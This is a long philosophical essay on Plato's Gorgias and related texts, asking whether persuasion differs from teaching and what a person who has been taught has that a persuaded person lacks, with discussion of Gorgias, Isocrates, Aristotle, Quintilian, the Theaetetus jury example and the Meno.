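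There were respectable reasons of this kind, too. *Soft Skills Are Hard Skills*, a historical article on what people have wanted from doctors, reports that Greek inscriptions regularly give both good character and technical excellence as grounds for choosing a public doctor, though the Athenian decree it cites dates from the first or second century CE, long after Plato. A less respectable reason was the doctor's status. Plastow notes that many doctors in Athens were foreigners and so had a lower standing than citizens. An orator who was a citizen could have used that against a foreign doctor without discussing medicine.

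Socrates could answer that he has already said the meeting must choose the most skilful person (455b). If the voters stick to that, the orator can win only by seeming to be the better doctor. This helps his case, but a belief that someone is a good doctor is still not a belief about health. His better defence is that he is only repeating Gorgias, who went on from the contest to claim that an orator speaks more persuasively than any professional on any subject. Socrates is entitled to hold him to that claim, even though the contest does not support it.

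### Whether experts can be out-persuaded

Socrates gives no reason for thinking that the orator would fail among people who know. He introduces the claim with "For surely," and Gorgias agrees (459a).

Wilburn's explanation is that knowledge is stable, so a speech cannot dislodge it as it can dislodge a belief. He finds the same assumption in the *Encomium of Helen*, where the real Gorgias blames people's ignorance for the power of speech to deceive them. If Helen had known how bitterly she would regret leaving home, nobody could have talked her into it. Wilburn also gives the example of Alcibiades, the politician who persuaded the Athenian assembly to send an expedition to Sicily over the objections of the more cautious Nicias. The expedition ended in defeat with terrible losses. If the citizens had known this would happen, his speech would have had no effect.

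In both of Wilburn's examples, the listeners would have known what the speaker was trying to hide or deny. Medical knowledge is different, because a doctor can have learned everything his teachers could teach him and still not know whether a particular patient will survive surgery. Plastow describes a set of model speeches by the orator Antiphon about a man who died after a beating. The defendant blames the doctor, who went ahead with a treatment although other doctors had warned him that it would kill a patient who could otherwise recover. The case is imaginary, but Antiphon expected readers to find it believable that doctors could disagree about whether a treatment would cure or kill a man. An audience of doctors who were unsure which side was right might well lean towards the better speaker.

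Socrates could reply that these doctors do not know the answer to that particular question, so they do not count as people who know. That would save the second step, but "those who know" would then mean whoever knew the answer to the question under discussion, not the medical profession. On a hard case, that might be nobody. The orator could then find ignorant audiences among doctors as well.

A weaker version of the step is easier to defend: doctors will catch many errors that a crowd would miss, so an impostor will do much worse in front of them, even if he sometimes fools them. This is enough for the worked example, in which the impostors fool the doctors 10% of the time.

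### Debates that the glibbest speaker wins

A Greek doctor of about Plato's time made a similar complaint about debates on the human body. His treatise *Nature of Man*, one of the medical writings later attributed to Hippocrates, opens by attacking speakers who claim that a human being consists of a single thing. One says it is air, another fire, another water and another earth, and each offers proofs that the writer thinks amount to nothing.

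The writer advises anyone who doubts this to go and listen to them. He says that when the same men debate before the same audience, nobody ever wins three times in a row. First one man wins, then another, then whoever happens to have "the most glib tongue" in front of the crowd. He concludes that none of them has correct knowledge, because a man who had it ought to win every time, provided that he explained it correctly.

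If the winner changes while the speakers and the audience stay the same, as he observes, something other than the truth must be deciding at least some of the debates, since the human body does not turn from air into fire between them. But it does not follow that all the speakers are ignorant. If Gorgias is right about the contest, a man who knows can lose repeatedly to a man who does not. In the worked example, candidates who know medicine fail to convince the crowd four times out of ten, so an Athenian who used the writer's test on them would dismiss nearly all the real doctors after a few debates.

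The proviso about explaining correctly might save the test if a man who knows loses only when he explains himself badly. But it is hard to see what would count as explaining medicine correctly to people who have never studied it, and Socrates has already said that a speaker in a public meeting has no time to teach them.

The writer also accuses doctors of the same mistake. Some say that a human being is all blood, others all bile, and a few all phlegm. He answers that if we were made of a single thing, we would never feel pain, because nothing in us could cause it. A reader with no medical training may find it hard to tell whether this argument is good or only glib.

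### From medicine to every art

In the sixth step Socrates extends his conclusion from medicine to all the other arts. Gorgias cannot object, because he had already claimed that the orator would beat every kind of professional. But medicine suits the argument unusually well, because sick people often recover with bad treatment or none, and die in spite of good treatment. Socrates also says a few pages later that many people seem to be in good physical condition when only a doctor or a trainer could tell that they are not (464a).

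Shipbuilding is different because citizens who have no idea how to build a ship can still see whether it floats. Socrates later says that would-be public builders should first ask whether their earlier buildings were any good (514b–c). Listeners can likewise judge a man who applies for a job as a musician and then has to play something. In arts like these, an orator might win a debate about the work but lose the job when asked for a sample. The generalisation is therefore most convincing where results are slow to appear or hard for outsiders to judge.

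The sixth step also contains a new claim about how orators succeed. Socrates has so far said that the orator is more convincing than the doctor, but now he says that the orator *appears to know better*. An orator can persuade without appearing to know anything. For example, an advocate who brings his client's weeping children into court may win over the jury that way. Socrates' description is still a reasonable guess for the contest, since a crowd that wants a doctor will want one who seems to know medicine.

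Socrates does not say what the "device of persuasion" is. Storey, in *Mere Appearances*, notices the same gap at 454, where Socrates never says what orators do instead of teaching. Orators may argue from what sounds likely. Wilburn cites a passage of Plato's *Phaedrus* in which Socrates mocks Gorgias and another Sicilian teacher, Tisias, for valuing the probable above the true. An orator might tell the crowd that sick people are weak, that food gives strength, and that the doctor, who wants the patient to stop eating, must therefore be a fool. Anyone can follow this argument, but only someone who has watched patients with the illness would know that eating makes it worse.

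Socrates later attributes the orator's success to pleasure. Flattery offers people whatever is most pleasant at the moment, and Storey explains that people without knowledge mistake the pleasant for the good. This is why a doctor would starve if he had to compete with a cook before children over which foods are healthy (464d–e).

### Whether the orator knows about justice

Gorgias does not take the argument as a criticism. He asks whether it isn't "a great convenience" to learn this one art, ignore all the others, and still be a match for the professionals (459c). Socrates postpones the question of whether the orator is a match for them and turns to another.

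Gorgias says that rhetoric deals with what is just and unjust (454b), and also that the orator can persuade people about anything. Storey thinks these claims contradict each other. Either way, the conclusion about medicine becomes more worrying if it extends to justice, because an orator who knows no medicine can leave the treatment to a doctor once the meeting is over, whereas courts and assemblies decide questions of justice themselves, on the orator's advice, and have no profession to hand the matter over to.

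Socrates asks whether the orator is as ignorant of right and wrong as he is of health, and has only found a way of appearing to know about them in front of people who are equally ignorant. Or must a pupil already know about right and wrong before he comes to Gorgias? If he does not, will Gorgias leave him ignorant and teach him to seem knowledgeable, and even to seem good when he isn't? Or will Gorgias be unable to teach him rhetoric at all until he has learned the truth about right and wrong (459c–e)? Gorgias replies that he supposes a pupil who happens not to know these things will learn them from him as well (460a).

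## The case for persuading people who cannot be taught

Gorgias loses the argument because he promises to teach justice. Before making that promise, he gives two reasons for valuing rhetoric even if it leaves listeners without knowledge, and later Greek and Roman teachers of rhetoric added more. Most of these defenders agree with Socrates that being persuaded is different from being taught, but deny that this discredits orators. Isocrates comes closest to rejecting the distinction, because he doubts that anyone has the knowledge that Socrates contrasts with belief.

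### The patient who refuses treatment

Gorgias says he has often gone with his brother, the doctor Herodicus, or with other doctors to see a patient who would not take medicine or let the doctor cut or burn him. When the doctor could not persuade the patient, Gorgias did, "by no other art than that of rhetoric", in Lamb's translation (456b).

Persuading a patient to accept treatment is a much better example for Gorgias than the contest for the post of doctor. The doctor has chosen the treatment, and nobody is trying to take his place. Gorgias can accept that he gave the patient belief without any knowledge of medicine, and add that he may have saved the man's life.

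More teaching also might not have helped. A doctor can explain in a few minutes that a gangrenous foot will kill the patient. If the patient believes this and still refuses amputation, he is probably afraid, and a longer explanation will not make him less afraid. An orator who can give him courage supplies something that the doctor's knowledge did not.

Socrates would not separate the patient's fear from ignorance. He later describes a sick man who avoids treatment because, like a child, he fears the pain of burning and cutting, and says the man evidently does not know what health is (479a–b). This fits the view that people harm themselves only out of ignorance, which Wilburn finds throughout the dialogue. If that view is right, someone could in principle teach the frightened patient. But Socrates argues with Callicles for more than half the dialogue without convincing him that the orderly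 life is better, and a man with gangrene could die before anyone managed to teach him.

A stronger Platonic reply is that the benefit in this case came from medicine. The same speech could have persuaded the patient to accept a useless operation from a quack, and Gorgias does not claim that he could tell a useful treatment from a useless one. He had told Socrates that rhetoric makes the doctor the orator's slave, but here he is assisting the doctor. The same reply applies to a public health campaign, or to an AI system that persuades people towards true beliefs, since somebody must first find out what is true.

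On this reply, Gorgias is still right that persuasion without teaching can do good when someone with the relevant knowledge directs it, but that is far from showing that rhetoric is the greatest good.

The example is also weaker for treatments that take a long time. A patient has to agree to an operation only once, but he has to keep to a diet for months while friends offer him food and advice. If belief changes as easily as Socrates thinks, Gorgias may have to persuade him repeatedly. Plato's late work the *Laws* describes a doctor who persuades patients himself, teaching each one as much as he can about the illness and prescribing nothing until he has won the patient's agreement (720d). Plato evidently saw that a doctor needs more than a correct prescription, but he did not conclude that the doctor needs an orator's help.

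### Boxing and blame

Immediately after boasting about the contest with the doctor, Gorgias warns that an orator must use his skill fairly. He compares rhetoric with boxing, wrestling and fighting in armour. A man might train at a wrestling school, become a good boxer and then hit his father and mother. Gorgias says this would be no reason to hate or expel his trainers, because they taught him to fight so that he could defend himself against enemies and wrongdoers. Likewise, if an orator uses his power unjustly, people should hate, expel or execute him, not his teacher (456c–457c). Gorgias earned his living by teaching in other people's cities, so he had a personal interest in this conclusion.

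Socrates bases his reply on Gorgias's promise to teach justice (460a). A man who has learned building is a builder, and a man who has learned music is a musician. By the same reasoning, a man who has learned what is just is just, and a just man never wishes to act unjustly. It follows that no pupil of Gorgias will ever misuse rhetoric, which contradicts Gorgias's earlier account of whom to blame when a pupil does (460b–461a).

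Socrates has found a contradiction, but he has not shown what is wrong with the boxing comparison. His argument depends on the step from knowing what is just to being just. Most people think a thief can know that stealing is wrong. Socrates disagrees because he thinks wrongdoing comes from ignorance, but he has not yet given Gorgias any reason to agree.

Gorgias could also withdraw his promise to teach justice. Polus protests that Gorgias made it only because he was ashamed to refuse, since nobody would deny knowing what is just and being able to teach it (461b–c). Without the promise, Gorgias could say that teachers of rhetoric do not teach justice, just as boxing trainers do not teach their pupils to love their parents.

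Plato could better reply that boxing and rhetoric require different knowledge to use well. A boxer can usually see who is attacking him, but an orator who wants to be fair has to know which defendant is innocent or which proposal will benefit the city. Rhetoric, as Gorgias describes it, does not give him this knowledge. An ignorant orator with good intentions could therefore do as much damage as a wicked one.

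Unlike a man who has been punched, citizens who have accepted a false claim do not know they have been wronged, because they think they have learned the truth. They cannot punish the orator for misusing his skill until they discover what he did, and by then they may already have acted on the claim, for example by sending out a fleet.

Gorgias could grant all this and still say that rhetoric is not to blame. Doctors can use their knowledge to poison people, and nobody wants to abolish medicine. But cities accept that danger because medicine also cures people. The boxing comparison protects a teacher from blame for a pupil's crimes, but it gives a city no reason to want its citizens to learn rhetoric.

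### Helen and Palamedes

The historical Gorgias had already suggested that most persuasion has to work without knowledge. His display speech in defence of Helen of Troy, *Gorgias' Encomium of Helen* in Rosamond Kent Sprague's 1972 collection of translations, argues that she went to Troy because of the gods, force, speech or love, and was innocent in each case. If speech persuaded her, he argues, she is excused because people rely on opinion (11).

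He gives three examples of how easily opinion changes (13). Astronomers replace one opinion about things nobody can see with another. A skilfully written but untrue speech persuades a large crowd in a debate. Philosophers argue so quickly that their listeners keep changing their minds.

If people must rely on belief about most things, it seems unfair to blame orators for leaving them with belief. Orators cannot sway people who have knowledge, but, as *Gorgias on Knowledge and the Powerlessness of Logos* points out, this limits orators very little in practice, because Gorgias thinks so few people have knowledge. Like Socrates, he ranks belief below knowledge, but he treats belief as the normal human condition.

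The *Helen* makes rhetoric harder to defend, however, because Gorgias compares persuasion with force and says that "the persuader, like a constrainer, does the wrong" (12). The Greek text of this section is uncertain, and translators disagree about how close the comparison is. In Sprague's collection, persuasion has the form of necessity but lacks its power, while in the version Wilburn quotes, it has the power but not the appearance. If Wilburn's version is right, and speech also acts on the soul as drugs act on the body (14), it becomes hard to say that the patient Gorgias persuaded at the bedside agreed to his operation.

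Another disputed sentence matters even more because it may rule out honest persuasion. In Sprague's collection, Gorgias says that everyone who persuades does so by "molding a false argument" (11). *Gorgias on Knowledge and the Powerlessness of Logos* translates the sentence as an exclamation about how many people have persuaded how many others with false speech. That reading would allow some persuaders to tell the truth, though the paper acknowledges that most interpreters take the sentence as a general statement.

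Gorgias presents one such case in the *Defense of Palamedes*, which Simon Fraser University provides in translation. Odysseus has accused Palamedes of betraying the Greek army at Troy. Palamedes knows he is innocent, but he has no witness, because nobody can witness something that did not happen (23).

Palamedes therefore argues from what is likely. To betray the army, he would have had to meet one of the enemy, and since they shared no language, they would have needed an interpreter, who could later have revealed the plot. A large bribe would have needed several men to carry it past the guards, and a small one would not have been worth the risk (6–12). He goes through the possible motives in the same way and concludes that treason would not have brought him power, wealth, honour or safety (13–19).

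He also asks whether Odysseus is accusing him from knowledge or from opinion. If Odysseus knows, he must have seen the crime, taken part in it or heard about it from someone who did. Otherwise he is asking for a man's death on the basis of opinion, "that most untrustworthy of things" (22–24).

Near the end, Palamedes says he will not use tears or the pleas of friends, which are useful before a crowd, and wants his judges to acquit him because he has taught them the truth (33). This is hard to reconcile with his admission two sections later that words cannot make the truth plain (35). *Gorgias on Knowledge and the Powerlessness of Logos* concludes that he can aim only to give the judges a true belief that he is innocent.

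Palamedes is perhaps the most sympathetic case for persuasion without knowledge. The facts that would clear him are in his own memory, which he cannot transfer to anyone else. If he refused to persuade people he could not teach, he would have to let them kill him.

Palamedes distinguishes knowledge from belief differently than Socrates does. He thinks people know about an event mainly because they saw it or took part in it, so a speech could not give the judges that knowledge however long it lasted. Socrates' example of teaching is arithmetic, where a pupil can check each step himself, but a court deals mostly with past events, which jurors cannot check this way.

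Isocrates, a younger teacher of rhetoric, noticed an exception. In his *Antidosis*, he tells an imaginary jury that they can vote with knowledge because he is on trial for his speeches, which he can read out to them. If he were on trial for his actions, they would have to guess what he had done from what he said (53–54).

A Platonist could reply to Palamedes that his accuser, Odysseus, can use persuasion too. In the legend, which Gorgias's audience knew, Palamedes is innocent and the false accusation succeeds. So although the innocent may need persuasion, it does not reliably save them.

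Even so, Plato seems to have taken the speech seriously. Wilburn thinks Plato drew on it directly in the *Apology*, his version of Socrates' defence at his trial, because the two works have so many similarities. Socrates, too, had to defend his life before jurors who mostly could not have known the truth about him.

An ancient summary that SFU's *VII. Gorgias* traces to Plutarch says the real Gorgias defined rhetoric as "aiming at persuading, not at teaching". But SFU notes that Socrates proposes this part of the definition in Plato's dialogue, so the summary is poor evidence that the real Gorgias ever said it.

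### Isocrates on judgement

Isocrates ran a school in Athens during Plato's lifetime, and ancient writers name him among Gorgias's pupils. In his *Antidosis* (trans. George Norlin, 1929), he repeats the boxing defence, asking whether anyone would blame the ancestors of men who used inherited money to abuse their fellow citizens, or the trainers of boxers who attacked people in the street (251–253).

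He avoids the promise that trapped Gorgias by saying that no art can put honesty and justice into people with depraved natures (274). But he thinks the wish to speak well can improve a person. Someone with this wish will choose honourable causes, study admirable actions for examples and try to earn a good name, because people believe speakers they respect (276–280).

A speaker who needs a good reputation has a reason to seem honest, but Socrates feared that Gorgias's pupils would learn only to seem honest (459e). Being honest may make it easier to seem honest, but Isocrates would have to show that clever frauds do not prosper, and the law courts he knew offered little evidence of that.

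His more original argument is about knowledge. In *Against the Sophists*, also in Norlin's 1929 translation, he says that people cannot foresee the future, and that Homer showed even the gods debating it (2). He ridicules teachers who promise that their pupils will know what to do in life and so become happy. These teachers claim to make people just, yet they have pupils deposit their fees with a third party because they do not trust the pupils to pay. He says ordinary people notice that those who rely on judgement are more consistent and successful than those who claim exact knowledge (8).

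In the *Antidosis*, Isocrates argues that no science can tell people what they should do or say, so he calls a man wise if he can usually reach the best course by conjecture (271). His word for conjecture is *doxa*, which Plato uses for mere opinion, but Norlin explains that Isocrates means a working judgement based on practical experience.

Isocrates denies that knowledge is available for the decisions that matter most, without claiming that belief and knowledge are the same. This makes Socrates' comparison with arithmetic misleading, because the assembly does not vote on questions like whether seven is odd. Isocrates thinks geometry and astronomy are good exercise for young minds but give no direct help with speaking or acting. If no one can know whether a war will go well, an orator has not failed the citizens by leaving them without that knowledge.

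Suppose one adviser is right about the city's affairs seven times out of ten and another four times out of ten. Neither knows what will happen, so both leave their listeners with belief rather than knowledge, and they fall on the same side of Socrates' division. A sensible city would still much prefer the first adviser.

A Platonist could reply that there can be experts even when the future is uncertain. A doctor may not know whether a patient will survive, yet he can treat the patient better than an orator can. Isocrates could agree and say that politicians also learn from training and experience. But then the city needs people who understand war, money and its neighbours, and they may not be its best speakers.

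Foreseeing events is also different from judging what is just. Citizens who cannot predict whether an attack on a neighbour will succeed may still know that it would be wrong. Socrates and Gorgias had agreed that rhetoric deals with what is just and unjust, so this reply addresses the central issue in their argument. The limits of foresight do not prove Isocrates' claim that there is no science of what people should do. Even someone who claims that an adviser was right seven times out of ten assumes there is some way to tell which course was best.

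Plato may have been answering Isocrates directly. Isocrates' *Against the Sophists* says that using rhetoric well takes "a vigorous and imaginative mind" (17). Socrates tells Gorgias that rhetoric is no art, only a practice for a soul that is bold, good at guessing and naturally clever with people (463a). Norlin thinks this is unmistakably a parody of Isocrates. If he is right, Plato turned the talent for conjecture that Isocrates was proud of into an insult. But the date of the *Gorgias* is uncertain, so it is hard to be sure who was answering whom.

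Isocrates also holds that persuading others is similar to thinking. He says that people use the same arguments in public as when they deliberate alone, and that the power to speak well is "the surest index of a sound understanding" (255–256). This contradicts Socrates' claim that an orator needs only to appear to know.

Isocrates is right that thinking often resembles a debate. But a man deciding whether to have an operation wants to find out whether it will help him. A man speaking to the assembly wants votes, and he may use an argument he has privately rejected because he thinks it will persuade people. The crowd hears only the argument, so it can easily mistake his fluency for understanding.

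### Aristotle on listeners who cannot follow a proof

Aristotle, who studied with Plato, accepts Socrates' distinction almost unchanged and uses it to defend rhetoric. In the first chapter of his *Rhetoric* he says that even a speaker with the most exact knowledge will not find it easy to convince some audiences, because "argument based on knowledge implies instruction", and some people cannot be instructed (1355a). A speaker must persuade them by starting from what everyone already believes.

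Socrates criticizes orators because persuasion is not teaching, but Aristotle argues that experts should learn rhetoric for the same reason. A builder may know that a harbour wall is about to collapse, but he will not get it repaired if he can convince only other builders.

Aristotle explains the difficulty in the next chapter, where he describes listeners who cannot take in a complicated argument or follow a long chain of reasoning (1357a). A speaker can help them by leaving out whatever they already know. To show that the athlete Dorieus won a contest with a crown as its prize, the speaker need only say that he won at Olympia, since everyone knows that Olympic victors receive crowns.

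A doctor could use this method to persuade a city to close a polluted well. He has no time to teach the citizens what he knows about disease, but he can remind them that the families who drink from the well have fallen ill, while their neighbours who use another well are healthy. The citizens do not learn medicine from this, and Socrates would say they have only belief. But the doctor has given them a good reason that they can assess for themselves, which he would not do by making them cry or claiming descent from a god.

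Aristotle is also more confident than Socrates about audiences. He says that people have "a sufficient natural instinct for what is true" and usually reach the truth. He thinks truth and justice naturally tend to win, so when judges decide wrongly, the losing speakers are to blame (1355a). On this view, the doctor who lost to Gorgias's orator was at fault for not arguing his case better.

Socrates would dispute that audiences have that instinct, since he compares the orator's audience to children choosing between a doctor and a cook. Adults are better judges than children, but Aristotle's claim is about how audiences usually behave, and he would need to look at many decisions to support it. Aristotle's advice to speakers is sound even if he is too optimistic about audiences, because a truthful speaker who knows no rhetoric may lose to a liar who does. This gives doctors a reason to learn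 rhetoric as a defense against impostors, but it does not show that a city is better off when both sides have learned it than when neither has.

A Platonist could also ask who decides that an audience cannot be taught. A speaker who is impatient or bad at explaining will be tempted to decide it too soon. A speaker who argues from what people already believe may also rely on false beliefs. Citizens who think that disease is a divine punishment might agree to close the well because a god has cursed it. They would be right to close it, but because they would not know that sewage had contaminated it, they might dig the next well beside the same sewer.

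Aristotle has another argument, closer to Isocrates. He says that no art theorises about individual cases (1356b). Medicine studies what helps patients of a certain kind, without a separate theory for each person. But the assembly has to decide about a particular wall or a particular war. Aristotle adds that the matters people deliberate about could turn out in more than one way, and no art settles them (1357a).

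This is a strong objection to Socrates' rule that a meeting should follow the most skilful person. The rule works for choosing a builder but not for deciding whether to build, as the case of Pericles' middle wall showed. Plato can answer only if there is an art of judging what is good for the city, as medicine is the art of judging what is good for the body. Socrates thinks there is, and says he is one of the few Athenians who attempt it (521d). But he does not claim to know the answers, and he names no living Athenian who does. Until such an expert appears, the citizens still have to decide, and they need someone to put the arguments to them.

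### Quintilian's claim that Plato was on his side

Quintilian, a Roman teacher of rhetoric in the first century CE, thought that critics had misread Plato. He discusses the *Gorgias* in the second book of *Institutio Oratoria*, his work on the training of orators, which Harold Butler translated in 1920. In Quintilian's summary, Socrates grants that Gorgias can persuade but not that he can teach (2.15.18).

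Quintilian dislikes definitions of rhetoric that depend on persuasion. He complains that one, covering persuasion on every subject, gives a fine name to people who use their gifts to encourage crime. He defines rhetoric as the knowledge of speaking well, and he holds that only a good man can speak well. So he accepts that persuading differs from teaching but rejects the definition that Gorgias agreed to at 453a.

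By Quintilian's definition, a wicked man cannot be an orator. But a jury still needs protection from a dishonest man who speaks brilliantly, even if he isn't called an orator.

Quintilian quotes Socrates as concluding that an orator must be just and that a just man must want to do just things (2.15.27), to show that Plato agreed with him. He accuses other writers of relying on extracts taken out of context, but *What Quintilian Wants Plato to Want* argues that his own quotation is open to the same criticism. In the dialogue, the words are a step in the argument that catches Gorgias in a contradiction. They depend on Gorgias's promise to teach justice, and Socrates says soon afterwards that finding out where the truth lies will take a long discussion (461a–b).

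Ancient readers disagreed about Plato's view. Dow says that Aristotle and Cicero thought Socrates rejected public speechmaking, while Olympiodorus, a much later follower of Plato, thought Socrates approved of a reformed kind. In the second century CE, the Greek orator Aelius Aristides treated Plato as an opponent and addressed a work to him, *To Plato: In Defence of Oratory*.

Dow sides with Aristotle and Cicero. He argues that when Socrates speaks of "good rhetoric" and "true politics" in the *Gorgias*, he means his own philosophical conversations. In the *Apology*, Socrates says that he advises people privately but has never come forward to advise the assembly. He refused even though his motives would have been better than those of most orators. Dow infers that Socrates saw a problem in the role itself, which a speaker could not remove by being a good man.

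If Dow is right, Plato does not support Quintilian, but Quintilian could still be right about rhetoric. Socrates says that a divine sign kept him out of politics, and other good men had no such sign. If they had all stayed out of politics too, the assembly would have had to choose among proposals from men who were not good.

Quintilian also argues that an orator may stir a judge's emotions if he cannot bring him to a fair decision in any other way, because judges are often untrained and sometimes have to be deceived to keep them from making a mistake (2.17.27–28). Socrates would have found this much harder to accept. Like Gorgias in his story about the patient, the orator persuades someone for a good end when explanation has failed. But Gorgias had a doctor beside him who knew what the patient needed. Quintilian's orator must decide for himself which verdict is fair before he misleads the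 judge into giving it, so he needs the knowledge of justice that Socrates asked Gorgias about.

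## What a taught person has that a persuaded person lacks

The patient whom Gorgias talks into an operation ends up believing something true, and so would the judges if Palamedes convinced them of his innocence. If they still lack something, Socrates has to say what it is, but in the *Gorgias* he does not, and his argument leaves open whether knowledge is simply true belief. Plato returns to the question in the *Theaetetus*, the *Meno* and the *Timaeus*, and his answers do not obviously agree.

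### The jury in the *Theaetetus*

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus* dates the dialogue to about 369 BCE, some years after the *Gorgias*. In it, Socrates asks Theaetetus, a young mathematician, what knowledge is. Theaetetus' second serious answer is that knowledge is true opinion. He explains that true opinion is "free from error" and that all its results are fine and good (*Theaetetus* 200e, trans. Harold Fowler, 1921).

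Socrates replies that the whole profession of orators and lawyers shows Theaetetus is wrong. They persuade people without teaching them, by making them believe whatever the speaker wants. He asks whether any teacher is clever enough to teach jurors the truth about a robbery or an assault they did not see, in the short time the water clock allows. Theaetetus thinks not, though he agrees that a speaker could persuade them. Socrates then supposes that a speaker has rightly persuaded the jurors about something that only an eyewitness can know. They vote on what they have heard and reach the correct verdict, so they have a true opinion without knowledge. Socrates concludes that true opinion and knowledge are different (201a–c).

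A single case of true belief without knowledge is enough to refute Theaetetus, and Socrates chooses one favorable to the orator, in which the speaker tells the jurors the truth and justice is done. A more honest speech would therefore not have given the jurors what they lack.

The example will not convince a reader who thinks the jurors do know who committed the robbery, so it depends on Socrates' two reasons for denying that they do.

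### Burnyeat's puzzle

Myles Burnyeat, a historian of ancient philosophy, argued in 1980 that the two reasons do not fit together. As Nawar (2013) explains in *Knowledge and True Belief at Theaetetus 201a–c*, Socrates first says that the speakers have too little time to teach the jurors, which implies that the jurors could come to know what happened if there were more time. He then says that only an eyewitness can know it, in which case more time would not help.

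Either reason would have been enough to refute Theaetetus, but the first implies that the jurors lack instruction, and the second that they lack experience of the robbery. If the city gave them a month and let them question everyone involved, they might come to know who the robber was, according to the first reason. The second rules this out, because they still would not have seen the robbery.

Plato may have been careless in restricting knowledge to eyewitnesses. Longworth (2015), in *Learning from Theaetetus*, reports that Jonathan Barnes, who replied to Burnyeat, suggested striking out the words that do this. But Socrates mentions eyewitnesses twice, so they seem to matter to him. Without the restriction, it is also unclear why jurors who reach the right verdict on what they have heard should lack knowledge.

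Barnes also described "epistemic categories", classes of truths that people can know only in a particular way. Nobody knows a truth in the visual category without having seen that it is so. Other truths might require a proof. The eyewitness rule would then apply to robberies but not to geometry, which a teacher can teach given enough time. Nawar thinks Socrates' wording supports this. Socrates speaks of things that people can know only by seeing them, which suggests that they can know other things in other ways. Similarly, someone who says that certain illnesses get better only if the patient sees a doctor implies that other illnesses get better without one.

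This removes the contradiction, but Socrates' remark about the clock was also about robberies, and if only eyewitnesses can know about robberies, he had no need to mention the time. Nawar treats the remark as a fallback argument that even if jurors could know about a crime without seeing it, a short persuasive speech would not give them that knowledge.

Lewis (1981), in *Knowledge and the Eyewitness*, points out a reading that makes better use of both reasons. Socrates may be speaking only of past events that nobody but an eyewitness can know about. If the owner's marked cups turn up in the thief's house, along with the tools that broke the door, jurors with enough time might work out what happened. But when two men fought alone in a dark street, the jurors can't work out who struck first, however long they have. Lewis thinks the Greek allows this reading as easily as one that covers all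 past events, so the passage does not commit Plato to the view that only eyewitnesses can know about the past.

Nawar also objects that Barnes's categories look arbitrary. Seeing can give knowledge of a robbery, and a lesson can give knowledge of geometry, but a persuasive speech apparently gives knowledge of neither. Listing the permitted routes to knowledge does not explain what they have in common, and Socrates had asked Theaetetus for a single account that covers every kind of knowledge (148d).

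### Getting it right by one's own ability

Nawar's own explanation is that people know something only if they get it right through an ability of their own. A witness uses his own sight and judgement, and a pupil who learns a proof works through the steps himself. When an orator persuades a juror, the juror's verdict is due to the orator's skill.

Nawar compares persuasion of this kind with hypnosis. A man believes that there are eight planets until a hypnotist makes him believe that there are fifteen. The man had to hear the hypnotist, but the hypnotist's abilities explain the new belief. They would also explain it if the hypnotist had replaced a false belief with the right number, and the man would deserve no credit for believing something true.

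Plato often describes listeners as passive. In the *Euthydemus*, Socrates compares writing speeches for juries to charming snakes and scorpions (290a). In the *Ion*, he tells a performer of Homer's poetry that he recites well because a god moves him, as a magnet holds up a chain of iron rings that have no power of their own (533d–e). In the *Republic*, by contrast, Socrates says that a pupil can already see and that the educator turns him to look in the right direction. He denies that education puts knowledge into a soul like sight into blind eyes (518b–d).

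Longworth doubts that activity and passivity separate the cases neatly. A witness sees a robbery partly because the robber is in front of him, and a juror has to use his mind to follow and accept a speech. Nawar answers the point about seeing with an earlier passage of the *Theaetetus*, where Socrates says that people see through their eyes but with their minds (184b–186e). But jurors listen with their minds too. Nawar grants that, by modern standards, a juror who weighs the evidence would be using his own abilities, but replies that Plato pictures juries as mobs that vote for the better speaker.

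In that case, the persuaded jurors lack knowledge only if Plato's picture of them is accurate. It has some support, since Lewis notes that Athens probably did not let jurors deliberate before they voted and made little effort to exclude biased ones. But jurors who heckled the speakers were not acting as if hypnotized.

Longworth's main objection is that even a perfectly careful listener may fail to gain knowledge. Two jurors in different courts, equally alert and critical, might each hear and accept a convincing and true account of a robbery. One hears it from someone who saw the robbery, and the other from someone who made the story up and happened to be right. Only the juror who heard the witness can have learned what happened, although both jurors used the same abilities in the same way.

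Nawar's condition may still be necessary for knowledge, but it cannot fully explain the difference between teaching and persuading, because that difference depends partly on the speaker. This fits Socrates' argument about the doctor, in which it matters that the orator knows no medicine.

### The road to Larissa

In Lamb's translation of Plato's *Meno* (1924), Socrates compares two guides to Larissa, a city in northern Greece. One knows the way, while the other has never been there but has a correct opinion about which road to take. Socrates says the second is just as good a guide as the first, so long as his opinion is correct (97a–b). His companion Meno asks why anybody should value knowledge more highly than correct opinion.

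Socrates answers with a legend about the sculptor Daedalus, whose statues could move. Such a statue is valuable if its owner ties it down, but otherwise it escapes like a runaway slave. True opinions also do only good while they stay, but they soon escape from the mind unless a person ties them down with "causal reasoning", or "an account of the reason why" in the plainer translation in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Text Analysis Presentation*. Once tied down, they become knowledge and stay put (97d–98a). Socrates admits that he is partly guessing, but says that one of the few things he would claim to know is that knowledge differs from correct opinion.

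This concedes a lot to Gorgias. If true belief guides action as well as knowledge does for as long as it lasts, the patient whom Gorgias persuaded may have needed nothing more. Socrates even says that Themistocles and other statesmen guided their cities by good opinion rather than knowledge, which is why they could not make other people like themselves (99b). They told the citizens what to do without passing on the ability to work it out.

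It is not obvious how "the reason why" applies to a road. A man who has walked to Larissa remembers that the road goes right at the river, so a stranger will have trouble convincing him that it goes left. But he may not know why it goes right. Burnyeat held that, for Plato, knowledge always requires understanding an explanation. Nawar objects that the traveller and the eyewitness would then lack knowledge, though Plato uses them as examples of people who know. A man who sees a robbery may not understand why it happened. Nawar thinks Burnyeat is largely right about the higher knowledge that philosophers seek, but not about all knowledge.

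Nawar seems right about the examples. But a pupil cannot see that two odd numbers always add up to an even one in the way he could see a road. He can try a few pairs, but to know that it holds for every pair he needs a reason, such as the one the teacher shows him with the counters. Medicine is similar, because nobody can see that a treatment will work for patients who have not yet fallen ill. So in the subjects that Socrates thinks people can teach, the pupil gains something closer to understanding than to what a witness has.

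Being able to repeat a reason for a true opinion is not enough for knowledge. After the jury example, Theaetetus proposes that knowledge is true opinion with an account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the jury also looks like a counterexample to this definition, since the jurors could presumably give an account of the crime by repeating what the advocate told them.

Socrates tests one version of the definition with a spelling lesson. A child writes "Theaetetus" correctly, letter by letter, but then misspells the beginning of "Theodorus", although the two names start with the same syllable (207e–208b). Although the child could list the letters of the first name, Socrates denies that he knew how to spell it. According to the Encyclopedia, such a child lacks the principles by which letters make up syllables and syllables make up names. This gap shows only when he has to write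 a different name.

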